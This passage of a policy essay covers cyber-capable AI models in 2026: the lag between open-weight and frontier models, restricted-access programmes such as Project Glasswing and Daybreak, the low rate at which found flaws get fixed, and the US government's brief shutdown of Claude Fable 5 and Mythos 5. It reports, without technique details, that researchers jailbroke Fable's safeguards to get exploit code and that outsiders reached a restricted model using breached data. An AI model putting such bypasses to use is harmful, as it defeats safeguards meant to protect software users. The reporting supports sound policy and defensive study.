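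The consequences so far fall between the calmest and the most alarming predictions. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, called "Black October", then strained the firms that respond to attacks. Lambert still expected faster growth in incidents rather than a sudden collapse, but he had become nervous about that prediction. The disclosures are not conclusive, since a rise in reported flaws can also mean that defenders are finding them. In a more worrying test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users to build working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

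This is some support for the claim that months matter, because the 10,000 vulnerabilities would have been open to attackers from April if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview. The evidence that anyone can lengthen the lag is weaker. Governments can limit access to chips, and companies can guard their weights and block distillation, but AISI's figures suggest that the cyber lag still shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Open developers can also choose to wait, but *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which adds little to a lag of several months.

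A longer lag also prolongs the advantage of the few companies that already have the capability. Toner's kind of delay limits that advantage because it is temporary, provided that somebody eventually publishes an equivalent.

### Barring American companies from Chinese models

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, in addition to the sanctions over distillation that Axios reported. Sanctions would punish a developer for how it made a model, while a ban would try to keep the model out of American businesses.

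Nobody has settled how a ban on Chinese models would work. In *Where the Weight Lies*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether the government could implement one. Officials could check large cloud companies, download sites and government contractors fairly easily, but they couldn't see what a small firm runs on its own server. They would also need to decide when a model stops being Chinese, since a company can fine-tune Kimi or Qwen, rename it and build it into a product.

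In 2024 the Commerce Department barred the Russian security company Kaspersky from selling or updating its software in the United States. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban affected even copies already installed. A similar ban on an AI model would not disable copies people had already downloaded, because they don't need updates to keep working.

Export controls don't fit the problem well either. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also in Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that they can help only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. The US government could in principle stop an American company from sending a model abroad, or a Chinese company from buying American chips, but it can't use an export rule to recall a Chinese model already on servers around the world.

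A ban would not stop most attackers, as Amodei pointed out in July, and it would put law-abiding American companies at a disadvantage. By Raschka's figures, an American firm that had to switch from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo would go from three months behind the frontier to six, while an attacker who kept using Kimi would stay three months behind. A narrower rule for power companies or the armed forces would be easier to defend, because a model might contain hidden behaviour that puts its users at risk, but that is a different danger from misuse.

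In early November, Tridgell and her co-authors were still discussing a hypothetical ban. Amodei's alternative, mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, would address misuse more directly, but an American requirement couldn't stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights. He concedes that testing would have to be global to work and include the Chinese government. He thinks this may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons made with AI.

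## Can defenders be given a capability before attackers have it?

The developer that first reaches a dangerous capability can choose who uses it until others catch up. If it chooses people who repair software, they may fix many vulnerabilities before an equally capable open-weight model is released. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the fullest guide to this kind of differential access.

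### Deciding who gets what

The institute describes three approaches, which become stricter as a model gets better at hacking. A developer can promote access to a low-risk capability by making it as widely available as possible, even publishing the weights, and by helping important defenders to use it. For riskier capabilities, it can manage access so that vetted defenders get more than the public. In one example, makers of operating systems get almost the full model. Smaller security companies can use it to build a test attack that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan a campaign against a particular target. Everyone else gets a model with the ordinary safeguards. For capabilities that would, say, let a criminal gang hack as well as a state, the institute would deny access by default and admit only a select few.

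To choose an approach, the developer tests each of the model's cyber skills and scores it from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's level is its highest score, so a model that scores 2 on one skill and 5 on another is at level 5. Safeguards can lower the level. If open-weight models already have the skill, restricting it mostly deprives defenders, and the developer may do better to promote it. The institute accepts that the score is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on factors such as how easily attackers and defenders can use the model.

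The developer then considers how much depends on each defender, and how well that defender could use the model and keep it secure. Companies such as Microsoft and Apple rate highly on both. A water utility matters just as much but may have nobody who can run the model, so it needs help as well as access. The institute puts both groups ahead of independent security researchers, who are skilled but have less depending on them. It also suggests that a government could keep a very capable model to itself and use it to test the defences of organisations that should not hold the model at all.

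### Who has been let in?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing with 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. About 50 partners soon had access to Claude Mythos Preview. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 more from over 15 countries, adding more power, water and healthcare organisations. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

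OpenAI lets more people apply. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels of access above ordinary use, which OpenAI describes in its help pages. The table compares these levels with Glasswing.

| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get in | About 200 organisations, as of June 2026 | Organisations and adults who apply | Businesses that apply |
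| Checks | Anthropic's security requirements | For individuals, an identity check, a paid account and a physical security key | Stronger verification, and separate approval for the newest cyber model |
| What users may do | Find and fix flaws, and simulate attacks | Review code, analyse malware, respond to attacks and test fixes | Also build working attacks and try to break into systems, with the owner's permission |

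Approved Daybreak users can't resell their access or build it into products for customers, although security companies can apply to do so through OpenAI's partner programme. SiliconANGLE reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red users, still won't look for weak points in live systems. GPT-6.2 Astra refuses fewer requests only for Red users, so independent researchers, who can normally apply only for Blue, face the same safeguards as the public when using it.

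OpenAI has said that deciding centrally who may defend themselves is neither practical nor appropriate, according to CyberScoop. But the company still decides who passes its checks, and it has become more cautious as its models have improved. In September it judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, and at first it let only trusted testers use the model's strongest abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

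Differential access also exists in biology. Organisations in biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for Claude Mythos 5.2, while the public gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with strong biology safeguards. This lets researchers continue work that the safeguards might block. But defenders get less of a head start than in software, because a scientist who discovers how a virus could become more dangerous has no equivalent of a software update to protect everyone from it.

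### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing quickly showed that a model could find more flaws than people could repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

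Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because companies often fix their own products without announcing it. They can check more of Anthropic's separate search of open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026) and in the May update. The November figures come from a comparison in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article.

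| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. In May, Anthropic had given three explanations for the low number of fixes. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time was left. Anthropic also missed some fixes that maintainers released without an announcement. But the shortage of fixes was partly real, because maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

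The harshest outside assessment, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reports 217 fixes by November, only 15 more than in September. That figure comes from Anthropic's public list of individual flaws, which is less complete than its dashboard, where fixes rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. VulnCheck is a security company that sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

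VulnCheck's doubts about quality are harder to dismiss. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed only six, all of low severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the severity ratings that Claude and software maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of findings are real covers only the 17% or so that outside firms had reviewed. Anthropic says the figure also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix.

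VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But a successful head start for defenders would also keep that number low, since the aim is to fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

Organisations fix flaws much faster in code they own. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to fix over 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. Open-source maintainers fixed less than a third as many flaws in seven months of Glasswing, though theirs may have been more serious. For many defenders, getting the strongest model may matter less than having staff who can fix the flaws a weaker one finds.

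### Where the head start is lost

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter urging action during the "defenders' window", as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported. For Glasswing, the window lasted at most about 170 days, from 7 April until late September, when the open-weight GLM-5.3 already had comparable capabilities. To close a flaw in time, somebody has to find, report and fix it, and users have to install the fix, all within those 170 days.

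Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. That figure presumably leaves out the flaws still waiting for a fix, which were the large majority. The company gave no figure for how long users took to install the fixes. The industry customarily keeps the details of a flaw private for about 45 days after a fix comes out, so the table assumes that a prompt user takes that long to install it. The table also assumes that the model finds the flaw on day 30, and its longer delays are invented.

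| | Prompt at every step | A hospital takes six months to update | The report waits five months for human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds the flaw | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| The maintainer gets the report | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
| The maintainer releases a fix | Day 44 | Day 44 | Day 194 |
| The user has installed it | Day 89 | Day 224 | Day 239 |
| Open model available on day 170 | 81 days to spare | 54 days too late | 69 days too late |

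A head start of this length is enough for a well-run company, but open-source projects lose much of it before the maintainer even hears about the flaw. In early November, almost seven months after the launch, about 87% of the possible flaws Anthropic had found were still unreported. Unless maintainers ask for unchecked reports, Anthropic has people confirm each finding before sending it, to avoid flooding projects with false alarms. By October they had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Of the 1,596 reports Anthropic had sent by May, 1,129 went out unchecked at maintainers' request, and since October projects have been able to sign up for such reports through a free scanning service. Unchecked reports arrive sooner, but maintainers have to work out which ones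 are wrong.

The table also understates what attackers can do, because it leaves out anything they could do before the open model arrives. The fix reveals the flaw, so anyone who hasn't updated is exposed from day 44. The article described in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) argues that AI agents can build attacks from even smaller public clues, which makes it harder to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Epoch AI's test with the unfinished Firefox update showed how cheap it has become to build attacks this way.

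Maintainers can't avoid the problem by keeping a fix secret, because anyone who found the flaw independently could still exploit it. They can shorten the dangerous period by releasing and installing fixes faster, preferably automatically. Anthropic also recommends protections that don't depend on any single fix, such as safer default settings and a second step when logging in.

Other developers can shorten the window too. In June Anthropic expected many AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. But within weeks of the April announcement OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview on cyber tests, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. GPT-5.5 was hosted and had safeguards, so not everyone could use it for attacks, but anyone who got past the safeguards no longer had to wait for an open model.

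### Who is left out?

In a 2026 memo that follows up the institute's original guide, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt support Glasswing and OpenAI's programme, but think both concentrate too much on handing out access and too little on what defenders do with it. Some of the people who wrote the guide make the same criticism in a Lawfare article. For example, a hospital's systems have to run all day, so installing every update would be disruptive and often unnecessary. The hospital needs to know which flaws attackers are likely to use, and how to protect a machine that it can't update.

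Cost is another barrier. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so few utilities could afford to have it monitor their networks all the time. They want the US government to negotiate access to cheaper models as well as the best ones, repair software that agencies wrote for themselves, and develop AI tools for operators who can't install every fix.

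Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restricting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. The companies can reply that small organisations benefit without being admitted. When Microsoft fixes Windows, every clinic that installs the update is safer. This is a good argument for starting with the makers of widely used software, but their updates won't fix a clinic's own badly configured network or a program that only a few clinics use. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as it had admitted by June.

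Volunteer maintainers receive the findings whether or not they have the model. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, and to include a suggested fix when it has one. It makes an exception for flaws that attackers are already using. But its free scanning service suits projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*. The projects in most trouble need labour more than another scan. One way to provide it is the Lightwell project run by Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, which had fixed 400 open-source flaws by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

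Admission can also be worth a lot of money. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that access to models now gives security companies a competitive advantage, so the AI developers help decide which of them succeed. If a developer restricts each new model to the same list, that advantage becomes permanent.

### Can the head start reach the wrong people?

Each new partner gives intruders another way in. If each partner independently had a 0.5% chance of letting an intruder use its account, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. Anyone who wants the programme to grow therefore has to accept a higher risk of leaks. These leaks would usually be less serious than the theft of a model's weights, because the developer can close a hijacked account once it notices the intrusion. Physical security keys and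 limits on where users can connect from make accounts harder to hijack.

A leaked list of unfixed flaws could do more lasting damage, because nobody can take it back and a thief could use it without any access to the model. This makes Anthropic's growing backlog a tempting target, which is a reason to report flaws quickly even when maintainers are slow to fix them.

Some approved users may also use the model to attack other people. The same test attack can be used to show a maintainer that a flaw is real or to break into a company that hasn't fixed it. According to the institute's guide, attackers and defenders need many of the same abilities. OpenAI tries to tell them apart by who the user is and who owns the system being tested, and it forbids testing without the owner's permission. Criminals have lied about having permission, as the hacker in Addis Ababa did. Checking a customer's identity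 makes lying riskier but doesn't prove that the owner agreed.

### Telling the government first

Developers sometimes give a government a head start. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before telling the public and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

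The two companies have not published their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

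Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both for other researchers to check without putting anyone at immediate risk. The December weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics of cryptography that people already rely on, so organisations have to replace the method itself rather than just correct a line of code.

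Telling the government first has a drawback for people who worry about concentrated power. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it could exploit the weaknesses it now knows about as well as help to remove them. The public has to trust it to put defence first. So far it has at least pressed for repairs. On 2 December it called for the move to post-quantum methods to be sped up immediately.

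Partial secrecy also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum methods. Independent cryptographers called it impractical, and it turned out to be unrelated. The NSA's urgent call came on Wednesday, along with a second official statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged before the companies explained themselves on Saturday. A clearer first announcement could have prevented some of this without revealing how the attacks work.

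Secrecy can't last long in any case, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already made such discoveries independently. Both had planned to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum methods, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A hospital that learns of the discoveries later and has to wait for its suppliers to replace old equipment will probably need much longer.

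## Who decides who may use a restricted model?

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves which outsiders could use their most capable models. The US government then began to take part by inviting developers to a voluntary review. Ten days later, it issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

### A voluntary review

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise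 compulsory licensing. Because the test measures only cyber skill, it could miss a model whose main danger is in biology.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised developers that staying out might still put them at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. That draft allowed a review of up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The length matters because a review can use up the defenders' head start. In the earlier Glasswing example, a user who acted promptly installed a fix with 81 days to spare. A 30-day wait for the government would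 have cut that margin to 51 days, and a 90-day wait would have made the fix nine days late.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved Glasswing partners. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model with two levels of safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, and at least five other companies also called senior officials. The article cites a source at Anthropic who said that the next day, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

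The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports a fuller account by David Sacks. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and the hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials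 asked Amodei to repair the barrier or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this concern during their talks about the jailbreak, and that it blocks access from China. The concern had some basis, since outsiders had gained access to the restricted model in April using information from a data breach. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first, so that the government could strengthen its own defences.

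Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over a narrow bypass would set a standard that halted almost all new releases. A source close to the company said the government had known about the launch in advance and had not objected.

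Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

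On the public evidence, Anthropic was right that this jailbreak added almost no risk. But the same technique might still unlock something worse than the harmless demonstration did, and officials may have had intelligence about China that they couldn't publish. They could also reverse a shutdown but not a theft. These are reasons to let the government act quickly on incomplete evidence, but they don't explain why it gave Anthropic so few details.

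### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

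Lutnick claimed two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The second ground matches the fear expressed in the letter, but the letter covered citizens of every country, including close allies.

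US export law can apply to technology that never leaves the country. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving someone a model's weights would fit this rule well, but a customer of a hosted model receives only its answers. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

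The government's best answer is that distillation could turn access into a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that a skilled engineer can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on foreign persons inside the United States exempts that version. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal position plausible and the facts murky. He suggested another theory, under which an answer that helps somebody build a controlled cyberweapon could itself be controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers.

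No court settled the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers and violated free-speech rights. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after access returned. The government can therefore try the same legal theory again.

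### From two models to lists of partners

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos 5. For a few days, approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while the public still couldn't use Fable, the safer version. This makes sense if officials trusted their knowledge of the users more than Fable's filters.

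The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The company had judged Sol to be below its own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and objected to making it the default, saying it keeps the best tools from defenders and others who need them. Sol reached the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a wider release (Quartz, 2026).

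Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for joint research and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

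Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. His letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, points out these gaps in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the action before a House committee in July. He testified that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, because the law did not require it. When a congressman asked how the government would get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal". The review is formally voluntary, but a developer that refuses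 it could face similar action.

In mid-July CNBC, citing anonymous sources, reported that the administration was taking control of the partner lists for new models, including those of Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. According to CNBC, a new programme called Gold Eagle would approve partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the developers to the government. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House denied it, and that an official said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

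Gold Eagle's announced purpose is different. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes a Treasury office that helps companies and agencies find, rank and repair software flaws, as the June order required. An office that coordinates repairs has good reason to want a say in who gets the tools, so both descriptions could be partly true. OpenAI has confirmed only that it sent the government names and heard back before it gave customers access.

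### Rules that only some companies have seen

On 1 August the administration finished its framework for reviewing models, and three days later it went through the framework with companies at the White House. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The White House decided not to publish the framework.

Sources described some of the framework's contents to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. Several officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. During the review, the model has to stay in a secure environment with detailed logs, and employees have limited access to it. If that limit applies to the developer's own researchers, it would reduce the private lead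 a company can otherwise gain from a delay.

The framework covers models that a developer can still withdraw and excludes open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. China's October draft on AI exports does roughly the opposite. The American exclusion protects open developers from a new gatekeeper but does little about misuse of the models they publish.

Part of the framework could reasonably stay secret, because developers can tune a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on questions they have seen, and a detailed list of dangerous skills could help attackers. Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing partners. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, although people outside the administration did not understand how the whitelist worked. That month, more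 than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the discussions.

It was also unclear in August whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, lost its early access to new models in September and regained it in October. Even a close ally with expert staff needs permission from someone in the United States to test a closed model before release.

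### Power over rivals, allies and critics

Whoever controls access to prevent misuse also gains power over people who intend no misuse, including business rivals. Amazon had a lot to lose from the shutdown because it supplies much of Anthropic's computing and has invested billions in the company, but it also develops its own models. Whatever Amazon's motives were, developers learned from the episode that a report about a competitor's safeguards might take its product off the market. A developer that knows the review rules can also plan its launches around them, which gives it an advantage over developers that weren't invited to the meeting and have to guess.

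Under the June letter, a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency both needed a licence. Allied countries lost access within hours, which strengthens the case for open weights as insurance, even in countries that worry about misuse.

A gatekeeper might use security as a pretext to punish its critics. After Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, including autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. When the export controls followed in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that cutting off Anthropic had been right. Sacks insisted that the two disputes were unconnected.

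In late August a federal court ruled that the Pentagon's designation was unlawful. Judge Lin wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic, which made no sense if it feared sabotage. The ruling shows that the fear of retaliation is realistic, but it did not concern the June letter, so it doesn't show that the letter was retaliation too. It came about six months after the designation, which is too slow to help against a shutdown that lasts 18 days.

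A gatekeeper can have this effect without punishing anyone. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House."

### Company, government or independent body?

Developers can also abuse their position. Anthropic placed hidden limits on helping users build frontier models, and these applied to independent researchers as well as competitors. The table compares the main parties that could decide who gets access.

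| | The developer | A government | An independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Customers can go to a rival, but an applicant it rejects may have no appeal | Courts and voters can correct it, though slowly, and secrecy gets in their way | Depends on who appoints its members and whether it has to publish its decisions |
| Expertise | Knows its own model best | Knows most about spies and criminals, but has fewer people who know the models | Can hire specialists, but needs access to the models |
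| Conflicts of interest | Gains from pleasing big customers and excluding competitors | May favour allies or punish critics, and may want the model for its own spies and soldiers | May depend on the companies or governments it judges for money and access |
| Reach of a mistake | One developer's models | Potentially every developer in the country | Small, unless the law makes its decisions binding |

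A developer's mistakes about access do the least damage when several rivals offer comparable models. A government is better placed to judge threats that no company can see, and it is the only one of the three that voters can remove. But if it refuses access, nobody in the country can turn to a competitor. An independent body avoids some of these conflicts only if it has its own funding and a legal right to access the models. The British institute, a public body outside the US government, showed how weak an evaluator is without such a right when it lost its access.

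Several gatekeepers could check one another, but the effect depends on whether an applicant needs approval from all of them or just one. Suppose a company and a government each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants and wrongly admit 10% of unsuitable ones, and their mistakes are independent. If an applicant needs approval from both, only 1% of unsuitable applicants get in, but 19% of suitable ones are shut out. If either approval is enough, 19% of unsuitable applicants get in and 1% of suitable ones are shut out. Requiring both approvals makes more sense for a model that could help start a pandemic than for one that mostly finds software bugs.

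Critics of the June shutdown, including Anthropic, don't deny that governments may sometimes need to block a model, and the main proposals would limit a gatekeeper's discretion without abolishing it. Days before the shutdown, Amodei argued that the government should be able to stop a release that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

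**Published criteria** would let a company know in advance what could get its model blocked, and let outsiders see whether officials treat competitors equally. Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models produced the same results. Mayer Brown suggests that the government could publish technical thresholds under an existing export-control category. The government could still keep its test questions classified.

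**An appeal** requires the gatekeeper to give reasons, which Anthropic lacked on 12 June. Some evidence will have to stay secret, so whoever hears the appeal needs clearance to see it and enough technical help to judge it. Appeals also have to be quick, or a company may give in before its hearing. Customers would need a way to take part too, since Legion had no say in an order it called an existential threat to its business.

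**Time limits** would make the gatekeeper justify a restriction again before extending it. The June order caps the government's exclusive access at 30 days, but it doesn't limit how long a model may then stay with trusted partners before the public gets it. Sol spent 13 days at that stage, but a later model could spend a year there, and its trusted partners would have little reason to complain.

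## What do the cryptography disputes of the 1990s show?

In the early 1990s the US government controlled the export of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but by 2000 it had dropped most of the restrictions. *From PGP to Mythos* (2026) calls these controls the most conspicuous failure in a long and mediocre record of export controls on cyber technology. Opponents of AI restrictions often cite the episode, along with two court rulings on whether computer code is speech.

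### PGP and the arms laws

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Americans could use any encryption they liked inside the country, but the law classed it as a munition. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that exporters needed a licence under the same laws that covered rocket launchers. Even offering a free program for download counted as an export.

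In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that brought strong encryption to ordinary computers. Each user has a public key, which anyone may know, and a matching private key. The sender's computer encrypts the message with a new random key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. Only the recipient's private key can decrypt the random key, which then decrypts the message, so strangers can exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a password.

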